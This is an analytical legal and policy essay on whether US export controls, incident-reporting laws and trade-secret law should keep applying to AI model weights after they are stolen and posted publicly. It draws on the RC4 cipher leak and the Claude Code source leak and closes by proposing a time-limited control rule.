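In a hypothetical case, an American company has a closed general-purpose model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. On Monday a foreign intruder copies the weights to his own computer. On Wednesday he posts them as a torrent that anyone can download without accepting any terms. On Thursday a start-up in São Paulo downloads them, and an American in Oregon puts a copy on a public mirror site. Neither took part in the theft, but both know about it from the news.

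The table covers a hypothetical theft in June 2025, assuming BIS had enforced ECCN 4E091 on schedule; in June 2026, a few days after the developer received a letter like Anthropic's; and in December 2026. BIS has not ruled on stolen weights in any of these scenarios. The first row follows fairly directly from the rules, and the other rows are inferences.

| | June 2025, with ECCN 4E091 enforced | June 2026, with a letter to the developer | December 2026 |
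|---|---|---|---|
| Control before the torrent | Licence required for any destination, with an exception for US and allied companies | Developer needs a licence for any foreign recipient; others face only the general limits | Only the general limits |
| Control after the torrent | Probably none under the EAR | Probably none under the EAR, though the developer should assume the letter still applies | Probably none under the EAR |
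| Whom a letter to the developer binds | The developer; the entry itself binds everyone else | The developer | The developer, if BIS sends one |
| Risk for the São Paulo start-up | Low for downloading; a closed model built from the weights might be controlled | Low | Low for the weights, but chips may require a licence |
| Risk for the Oregon mirror | Low if the weights count as published, severe if they do not | Low | Low |

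#### With ECCN 4E091 in force

The weights are controlled on Monday and Tuesday, wherever they are. The intruder violated both the EAR and computer crime law by taking them. If he privately sends a copy to another foreigner on Tuesday, he violates the EAR again.

On this reading, the torrent publishes the weights, which takes them outside ECCN 4E091 and the EAR altogether. The start-up needs no licence to download them, and the mirror site needs none to offer them. If BIS rejected this reading, the Oregon operator would be in serious legal trouble. Posting the weights would count as exporting them to the whole world under a rule with a presumption of denial, and it would be hard for him to claim he didn't know about the theft, because he had read about it.

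The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also covered certain weights produced abroad with advanced American chips, including weights made by further training an existing model. If the start-up had done enough extra training on the uncontrolled model and kept the new weights private, those weights could have been controlled. It could then have published them without a licence, but might have needed one to send them to a single partner in Argentina.

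#### Under a letter to the developer

The is-informed letter covers the same weights, but it imposes a licence requirement only on the company that receives it. The intruder received no letter, so he might not violate the EAR by taking the weights abroad, unless he sends them to a destination or user covered by the general limits. The theft is still illegal under other laws. Under ECCN 4E091, the same act was an export violation because the licence requirement applied to the weights rather than to one company.

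The letter doesn't bind the Oregon operator either, even if he has read it in the newspaper, because it imposes a licence requirement on someone else. BIS could write to him directly, but section 744.22 applies only to items subject to the EAR, and the weights stopped being subject to the EAR on Wednesday. He might take down the mirror anyway, since few people running a website want to test this argument under threat of prosecution.

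By the same logic, the developer no longer needs a licence to send the published weights to a foreign employee, or to let foreigners use the hosted model if the model is all that the service reveals. The government could reply that the 2018 Act lets it control emerging technology regardless of section 734.7, or that the service contains unpublished parts. The second reply has some force, because the torrent doesn't include newer versions of the model, safety filters or internal documents. The developer would be wise to keep complying until BIS says otherwise.

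In the meantime, the developer's customers may be worse off than people who use the stolen copy. If the developer shuts down the model for everyone, as Anthropic did, an American hospital loses access while the start-up in São Paulo runs the weights without filters. Officials would then have good reason to withdraw the letter, but they might hesitate to reward the theft.

#### In December 2026

With ECCN 4E091 gone and the June letter withdrawn, the intruder and anyone he gave a private copy to would need a licence only for particular destinations, users and uses. Most of those requirements also end once the weights are released by torrent. General Prohibition Seven still applies to the Oregon operator, but it is not clear that posting the weights on a public website counts as knowingly supplying them to a foreign weapons programme.

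This is close to LLaMA's position. The main difference is that the Commerce Department has now shown it can restrict a named model within hours. If the developer reports the theft, BIS can send the developer a letter restricting the model the same day, but the letter won't bind the intruder. To keep control after publication, BIS would have to amend the definition of "published", as it did for gun files in 2020, and the new rule would raise the unresolved question of whether weights are speech.

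On all three dates, the developer may also have claims for copyright or trade-secret infringement, and its lawyers would probably contact the mirror site before BIS did. Incident-reporting laws are a separate matter.

### Where controls can still work

If weights are already public, officials can still control other things people need to use them. Khawam argued in September 2026 that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models even after developers have lost control of them, but only if the controls target the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is useful if many users depend on something that a few identifiable companies supply. Weights no longer qualify once they have been shared by torrent, because anyone who downloads them can supply them to others.

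Under the rules in force in December 2026, chips are the clearest candidate for what export controls can still restrict after a model leaks. A start-up in São Paulo can download the stolen model freely, but BIS's November rule added Brazil to the countries where exports of advanced chips need a licence, with an exclusion for companies headquartered in the United States. The same rule restricts chip exports to data centres that provide companies from China and certain other places with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

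Training a leading model takes many more chips than the threshold, but running one takes far fewer. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips could hold the weights, and 16 would leave some room for the calculations. This is about 2% of the threshold. The data-centre control could therefore hinder a company that wanted to retrain a stolen model or sell it to millions of people, but a small group using it for cyberattacks could stay far below the limit.

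Hosting sites are another possible point of control, because most people find models through a few large catalogues. The journalist Tony Peng, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. The article argues that safety reviews are useless unless the government can restrict dangerous open models that fail them. Peng is right that a ban would not remove the torrent, but it could still reduce casual use and keep the model out of commercial products. That may help if the main danger comes from careless users rather than determined ones. But BIS could not impose such a ban under its present rules, because they exclude published technology.

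The government can best control access to a model through its developer while the developer has the only copy. Lutnick's letter took effect within hours because Anthropic held the weights and could switch off the servers. If the weights had already been on a torrent, the same letter would have reached Anthropic but not the other holders, who would have been less likely to obey it.

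## Whether control obligations should outlast a leak

BIS could amend its definition of "published" to keep a stolen model under export control after a thief posts it. The State Department proposed much the same for military data in 2015. The value of such a rule depends on whom it would stop and how much it would burden the people who obey it. The developer's duties are a separate matter, because a developer that has no duties after a leak has less reason to prevent one.

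### Reasons for a government to keep control

If publication ends control, anyone with access to a controlled file can undo the government's decision by publishing it. That is a good reason to punish leakers but a weaker reason to restrict everyone else, because a penalty for the release would deter leakers whether or not the file stayed under control. The ITAR already penalise an unlicensed release. The EAR probably do not penalise posting a file to an open website, but BIS could add such a penalty without changing the file's status.

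Control may also delay the spread of leaked information. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials wanted export controls to slow the spread of strong encryption. They never expected the controls to work forever, and accepted that intelligence agencies would gradually lose access to foreign messages. The value of a delay depends on what has leaked. Keeping an engine process sheet from a foreign factory for six months achieves little, because engines stay in service for decades. Open models may overtake a leading AI model within a year or two, so a six-month delay could cover a large part of the time in which the stolen model has an advantage over them.

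Reputable companies are the most likely to obey a ban on using a model. Mark MacCarthy, an adjunct professor at Georgetown University, argues in Tech Policy Press that users of a banned model would still need a hosting platform or rented servers, and that an American ban can apply to both. A ban would drive the model underground, and ordinary businesses would not want to use it there. MacCarthy concedes that offshore facilities are a real problem and proposes cooperating with China to address it. He was writing about open models that fail a safety review, but the argument applies equally to stolen ones. It is weaker for a small group that owns the sixteen or so chips needed to run a very large model.

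Finally, a leak is seldom complete. The thief may have taken the weights but not the safety filters, the training data or the next version. This does not by itself justify controlling the published part, because all the legal tests described so far keep unpublished material under control anyway. But a rule against discussing the leaked material at all is easier to follow than one that allows discussion of only the published part. An engineer who may freely discuss a leaked process sheet with a foreign customer will probably get a question that the sheet does not answer, and she may answer it before she notices that she has gone too far.

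### Reasons to let it go

The main objection is that control after a leak restricts the wrong people. After the leak, a licence requirement that had kept the file from both a foreign weapons laboratory and an American hospital's research partner abroad may keep it only from the partner.

Enforcement also becomes selective. If 50,000 people have downloaded a file, prosecutors will pursue very few of them, and the easiest to find are those who used their own names, such as academics and established companies. Officials could then use the rule against people they disliked for other reasons. Many crimes are rarely prosecuted, and that doesn't make the laws against them unfair, but the risk of such misuse is greater when the forbidden act is copying something openly available.

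Defenders also need the leaked material. A bank that expects criminals to use a stolen model will want to test its systems against it, and researchers may want to learn to recognise the model's output. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the loss of safety and security research among the drawbacks of restricting weights. The agency was discussing models that developers release on purpose, which researchers can study with the help of the developer's documents. Outsiders studying a stolen model may have only the weights.

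A government could address this by licensing trusted researchers, but licences take time, and an attacker can start work on the day of the leak. When the Commerce Department took over encryption controls in 1996, it told exporters to allow 40 days for an application. Research teams also often include foreign nationals, so even work inside one American laboratory could require a deemed export licence.

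### The RC4 cipher

The 1994 leak of the RC4 cipher can be used to test both sets of arguments. In September of that year, someone anonymously sent RC4's source code to the Cypherpunks mailing list, whose members discussed encryption and opposed government limits on it. RC4 uses a secret key to generate a long stream of random-looking bytes, which it mixes with the message. A recipient with the same key can generate the same stream and remove it. Ron Rivest had designed the cipher in 1987 for RSA Data Security, which kept the method secret while licensing it to companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Lotus.

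Encryption was then on the Munitions List. Under an arrangement from 1992, however, companies could export mass-market software that used RC4 with a key of 40 bits. Such a key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. The National Research Council describes a student who broke a 40-bit message in January 1996 with a single $83,000 computer that tried about 830,000 keys per second. At that speed, trying every key takes:

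2^40 keys ÷ 830,000 keys per second ≈ 1.3 million seconds ≈ 15 days

Every extra bit doubles the time, so trying every 128-bit key on the same computer would take about 10^25 years. RC4 works with long keys as well as short ones, so anyone abroad who had the posted code could write the strong version that American companies were not allowed to sell them.

RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, called the posting a misappropriation of the company's intellectual property and said that the Customs Service and the FBI were investigating (King, 1994, *RSA Data Security Says Exposed Code Poses No Threat*). The company's written warning was more careful. Eric (1994), a critic on the mailing list, pointed out in *RC4* that RSA complained of stolen trade secrets without stating that the posted code was one of them. RSA had the same difficulty as an intelligence agency after a leak, since a clear complaint would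 have confirmed that the code was genuine. But programmers soon showed that it was by checking that it produced the same output as licensed software.

It was unclear how the leak would affect RSA's export permission. Blaze (1994), in *RC4 article in Saturday (Sept 17) New York Times*, summarised an interview in which Bidzos suggested that RSA had promised to keep the algorithm confidential in return for export approval, and that the National Security Agency might now revoke that approval. A message from the previous year, forwarded by Gillogly (1994) in *Re*, gives a different account. Its writer had asked the agency, which told him that it would be "delighted" to see RC4 published and that it was RSA that wanted secrecy. Both accounts are second-hand. The National Research Council found the 40-bit exemption still in place in 1996, after the algorithm had appeared on the internet. Revoking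 the exemption would have punished RSA and its customers without removing the code from any foreign computer.

The controls on strong encryption also survived. They had never depended on keeping RC4 secret, so the leak gave officials no legal reason to drop them. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), kept encryption software under control "even when publicly available". President Clinton had determined that exports could do harm even if comparable products were available from other countries, and he set aside the usual procedures for considering foreign availability. The government then loosened the controls in steps. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes looser rules for medium-strength encryption and certain customers in 1998, and an announcement in September 1999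 that most foreign users could have keys of any length after a technical review. The new regulations followed in January 2000, more than five years after the leak.

It is hard to say how much the controls achieved in those years. The National Research Council concluded that they had noticeably slowed the use of encryption abroad. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies offered general-purpose software with encryption built in. Most people use whatever comes with the program they already have, so restricting Microsoft and Lotus mattered even though the algorithm was freely available. This is probably the best evidence for the argument about reputable companies. But the Council also noted that major powers used their own ciphers, and that encryption was not common inside the United States either, where no export rule applied,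 so some of the slow growth abroad must have been due to lack of interest.

The burden on people who followed the rules is easier to document. McLellan (2000), a consultant to RSA, reports in the message *Re* that many companies were selling products with unlicensed copies of the RC4 cipher, often under the name "ARC4", and that he knew of no lawsuit against any of them. Although anyone could download the cipher, RSA's own Australian subsidiary had to prove to Australian and American export officials that its version came entirely from non-American sources.

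As for defenders, Bidzos himself said that publication would reassure customers who suspected a hidden trapdoor. John Gilmore, a programmer and civil-liberties activist, thought public study might reveal the cipher's true strength, which could even make RSA money (Gilmore, 1994, *RC4*). Instead, researchers found weaknesses. Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed that the second byte of the stream is zero about once in 128 times, twice as often as it should be. In 2001 they and Scott Fluhrer described a more serious flaw. Others used it to break the encryption on early Wi-Fi networks, and the industry replaced that encryption. Attackers could read the same papers, but by McLellan's count RSA's version of the cipher was on half a billion machines, and their owners were better off learning about its flaws from academics than from an attack.

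RC4 is an imperfect test because nobody knows how the poster got the code. Gilmore thought it more likely that someone had reverse-engineered it from publicly sold software, in which case the poster may have broken no promise or law. The cipher is also only a few lines long, so an engineer who has read it can write it again, and deleting copies achieves nothing. Removing copies of a language model's weights might do more to slow their spread, because nobody can rewrite them from memory.

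### How far takedowns slow a leaked file

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), a file in a routine release pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files. Within hours, people copied the code across GitHub. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. The archive did not include model weights.

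Anthropic sent copyright notices, as Meta had done in 2023. PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reports that GitHub first applied them to a network of about 8,100 repositories, and that Anthropic then reduced its request to one repository and 96 copies. The Innovation Attorney's *The Claude Source Code Leak* credits the company with removing thousands of direct copies. The notices also mistakenly disabled parts of Anthropic's own public repository, and they did not affect copies on decentralised platforms. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* adds that the affair led to a separate project called Claw-Code.

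The figure of 8,100 is not a reliable count of leaked copies, because Anthropic withdrew most of the notices. The delay argument depends most on how many people looked for the code, failed to find it and gave up, and no one seems to have measured that. Notices can evidently clear a popular site within days, but they do much less to stop someone who knows where else to look. Meta had a similar experience with the LLaMA torrent.

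Their size may give model weights some protection. The Claude Code file was about 60 megabytes, which takes five seconds to download at 100 megabits per second. A trillion-parameter model of 1,000 gigabytes would take 22 hours. Fewer people will store or share such a large file, so a host that removes it on the first day might stop many downloads before they finish. But a few determined people with complete copies are enough to keep a torrent going, and no developer of a very large model has yet had to test this protection in public.

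### Duties that a leak does not end

An illegal export remains a violation the developer can report after the file becomes public, whether or not the government continues to control the file. Under Section 127.12 of the ITAR, the State Department strongly encourages companies to disclose their own violations, first in a notice immediately after discovery and then in a full account within 60 days. Disclosure is voluntary, but it can reduce a penalty, and the Department counts a failure to report against the company.

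Section 126.1(e) requires anyone who knows or has reason to know of an unlicensed transfer of military items or data to an embargoed country, such as China or Russia, to inform the Department immediately. If the company that made the jet-engine part learns from the forum's operators that someone in China has downloaded its military process sheet, the compliance officer should assume that this duty applies and not wait for the 60 days to run.

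A company that voluntarily discloses an illegal export to BIS after a leak can also ask, under section 764.5 of the EAR, for permission to go on handling the items. It may need permission because it knows about the illegal export, so General Prohibition Ten could stop it from dealing in the items.

California's newer law on AI incidents, SB 53, covers very few thefts of weights. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it counts unauthorized access to weights or their theft as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer then has 15 days from discovery to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a thief posted a leading model online, the developer would not have to report it to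 the state as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt or killed, when it would be too late to slow the file's spread.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) also limits what a developer can argue after a leak. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes the danger of information that people can already get in similar form, but only if they can get it from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore cannot dismiss the dangers of its hosted model by arguing that the stolen copy gives the same answers.

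New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report the theft or accidental release of weights if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments align the Act with California's law, so developers probably no longer have to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. Reports are due within 72 hours, a stricter deadline than California's, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

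The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI handles theft more sensibly. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the removal of its weights, within five days of learning of it, even if nobody has been injured. The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce that duty from August 2026.

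| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITAR 127.12 | The company believes it may have violated the ITAR | Notice immediately, full account within 60 days of it | In force, voluntary |
| ITAR 126.1(e) | Knowledge, or reason to know, of an unlicensed transfer to an embargoed country | Immediately | In force, mandatory |
| EAR 764.5 | The company believes it may have violated the EAR | For significant violations, notice as soon as possible and full account within 180 days of it | In force, voluntary |
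| California SB 53 | Theft of weights that results in death or bodily injury, among other incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger to life | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably the same kinds of incident as in California | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Five days | In effect for companies that signed it |

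Most of these deadlines suit investigators studying an incident afterwards. A government that wants to remove copies from hosts before they spread needs to hear about a theft within hours, and none of the U.S. AI laws in the table requires such fast reporting for a theft alone.

### Whether a developer may treat its leaked model as open

The developer's duty to protect its own copies of the weights should continue after a leak, and nothing in American export law suggests that a leak ends it. Guarding the exact file that everyone can download protects very little, but the same servers probably hold later versions, specialised versions for particular customers and records of how the company trained the model. These may be more useful to a thief who can compare them with the leaked weights.

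The rules on AI security are less clear about the leaked version. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they protect "unreleased" weights. In ordinary English, a company has not released a model that somebody stole from it, so the duty presumably continues. Under the EU code, companies commit to securing a model until its weights are publicly available for download or securely deleted. The code does not specify who must have made the weights available, so, read literally, a thief could end the commitment for that model by posting them. The code also exempts any model that is less capable than one the public can download, so one company's leak might relax the commitments of several competitors. The moving threshold in BIS's old entry for model weights could have had a similar effect.

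The EU AI Act exempts developers of some open models from certain paperwork, but only if they have released the models under a free and open-source licence. A leaked model has no such licence, so its developer must still file the paperwork.

If a leak did end a developer's obligations, careless companies would benefit. The incentive to be careless is probably small for a company that earns its money by selling access to its best model, since a leak could cost it far more than compliance does. NovelAI, whose image generator leaked in 2022, had a strong commercial reason to protect it. A company has less reason to protect an old model that no longer earns much, even if the model is still dangerous. Mistral's relaxed response to the leak of Miqu, which it described as an old model, suggests that a company may care little about such a leak.

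Embarrassment alone does not reliably prevent leaks either. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the March leak came only days after Anthropic had accidentally revealed the existence of its Mythos model, and the company had exposed similar source code in February 2025. None of these leaks included model weights, and there is no sign that Anthropic wanted them to happen.

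If a leak ended control, a company might stage one to supply a foreign customer who cannot get a licence. An executive could quietly let an employee post the weights, and the customer could download them while the company expressed regret. The company would have reason to do this only if it could not publish the weights itself. BIS's 2025 rule excluded open-weight models, so a developer could have escaped control by openly publishing its model. A staged leak would be more tempting under the ITAR, or under any future rule that required permission to publish. Investigators would struggle to prove that the executive intended the leak if the company blamed incompetence.

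The simplest answer is to let the developer use the leaked weights as freely as anyone else can, while keeping it liable for any failure to secure them. The leak would then give it no advantage over its competitors.

### How trade-secret law handles the same problem

American trade-secret law already makes roughly this distinction between the person who leaks a secret and people who later download it. In *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma* (1995), the Church of Scientology's rights-holding company sued over confidential scriptures that Arnaldo Lerma, a former member, had posted on the internet. The scriptures had also been in an open court file in California for 28 months, although church members had regularly borrowed the file to keep others from reading it. The *Washington Post* had obtained a copy from the court and quoted from it. A federal judge in Virginia rejected the trade-secret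 claim against the newspaper, reasoning that posting a secret on the internet effectively makes it public. She said the person who first posts it may still be liable, but someone who merely downloads it is not.

California's Court of Appeal was more cautious in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), the dispute over the program that defeated DVD copy protection. It refused to assume that every internet posting destroys a secret, because a posting could be so obscure or brief that competitors never learn of it. That reasoning did not protect the DVD program, which had reached a worldwide audience before the association asked for an injunction. The EAR have no equivalent test for obscure or brief postings.

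Two other features of trade-secret law would be useful in export control. Under the uniform act that most states have adopted, a court may keep an injunction against a wrongdoer in force for a reasonable time after the secret becomes public, to remove the head start he gained from the wrongdoing. The act also protects only owners who made reasonable efforts to keep the secret, so a careless company loses rights rather than being released from obligations.

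The comparison with trade secrets has a serious limit. A trade secret is valuable because competitors lack it, and once they all have it there is nothing left to protect. But if five countries know how to build a weapon, there may still be good reason to keep the method from a sixth. A government could therefore reasonably want to control a file that no longer qualifies as a trade secret.

RSA's experience shows that an owner's claims may be worth little by that stage. When code for another of its ciphers leaked in 1996, the company reserved all its rights "despite such unauthorized use and disclosure" (Baldwin, 1996, *RC2 Source Code*). According to McLellan, the RC4 affair persuaded RSA and many other companies to rely on patents. A patent can survive publication because it restricts what people do with an idea and doesn't depend on secrecy. The closest equivalents in export control are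 limits on dangerous customers and uses, and on the chips that Khawam would treat as chokepoints.

### Four possible rules

After a leak, a government could count the information as public only if an official approves its release, or as soon as the public has it. It could also punish only people who know of the leak, or keep the information controlled until an official announces that control has ended. Suppose a thief posts the weights of a powerful American model whose export requires a licence. An American researcher wants to study the model with a colleague in Canada, and a German company wants to buy it from the developer.

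| Rule | Leaker | Developer | Researcher | Foreign buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval required | Liable, and cannot end control | Needs a licence to sell weights that are already online | Needs a licence to share them with her colleague | Must wait for the licence, or use the torrent |
| Factual test | Needs a separate offence to be liable for the posting | May sell the same weights freely | Free to share them | Free to buy or download them |
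| Liability for those who know | Liable | Always restricted, because it knows | Restricted once she reads about the theft | Safe only if he does not know |
| Official end of control | Liable, even after control ends | Restricted until the announcement | Restricted until the announcement | Must wait for the announcement |

An approval requirement gives the leaker the least power. It suits military secrets that few outsiders could use without help, because a foreign factory that has the drawing may still need the American manufacturer's engineers. The requirement is a poor fit for model weights, since the German company can run the stolen copy on its own. The developer would mainly lose a customer, and the customer would lose safety updates.

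Under a factual test, the researcher can start at once and nobody has to trace a file's history. But the test gives a leaker who wants to end control an incentive to spread the file as widely as possible. A separate offence for unauthorized release would reduce that incentive, and BIS would have to write it clearly enough that it did not cover scientists who publish their own work.

Basing liability on knowing about the leak might be a reasonable compromise for an obscure document, but it would work poorly for a famous leak. When everyone has read about the leak, as with LLaMA, the rule restricts nearly everyone in the country and is in effect an approval requirement. It would also face a First Amendment challenge based on *Bartnicki*.

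If control ends by official decision, everyone can look up the date. The decision would confirm that the leaked model is genuine, but this does little harm, since anyone can run the model and see. However, officials have no reason to hurry, because someone who ends control too early may be blamed for an attack, while few people will notice if it ends a year late. Control could therefore last too long, as the slow retreat from encryption controls after the RC4 posting suggests.

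The most defensible rule for leaked weights is probably to keep them under control for a short period, then apply a factual test of whether they are still hard to get. Releasing the file without permission would be an offence in itself. For a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, hosts and exporters who had received an official notice could not pass the weights on, though researchers could study them with colleagues in allied countries. Control would then end automatically unless BIS published a finding that the weights were still hard to get. The developer would remain responsible throughout for its security failures and its unpublished versions.

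Even this modest rule could do more harm than good if it applied to every leaked model. LLaMA's weights appeared on 3 March 2023, so a 90-day period would have ended on 1 June. Alpaca and Vicuna both appeared in the first month, and the rule could have kept American hosts from distributing Vicuna while developers elsewhere kept using the torrented weights. The risk of spam and fraud, which worried the senators, would hardly have justified a three-month delay. Substantial help with biological weapons might justify one, if officials had evidence before the leak that the model could provide it.
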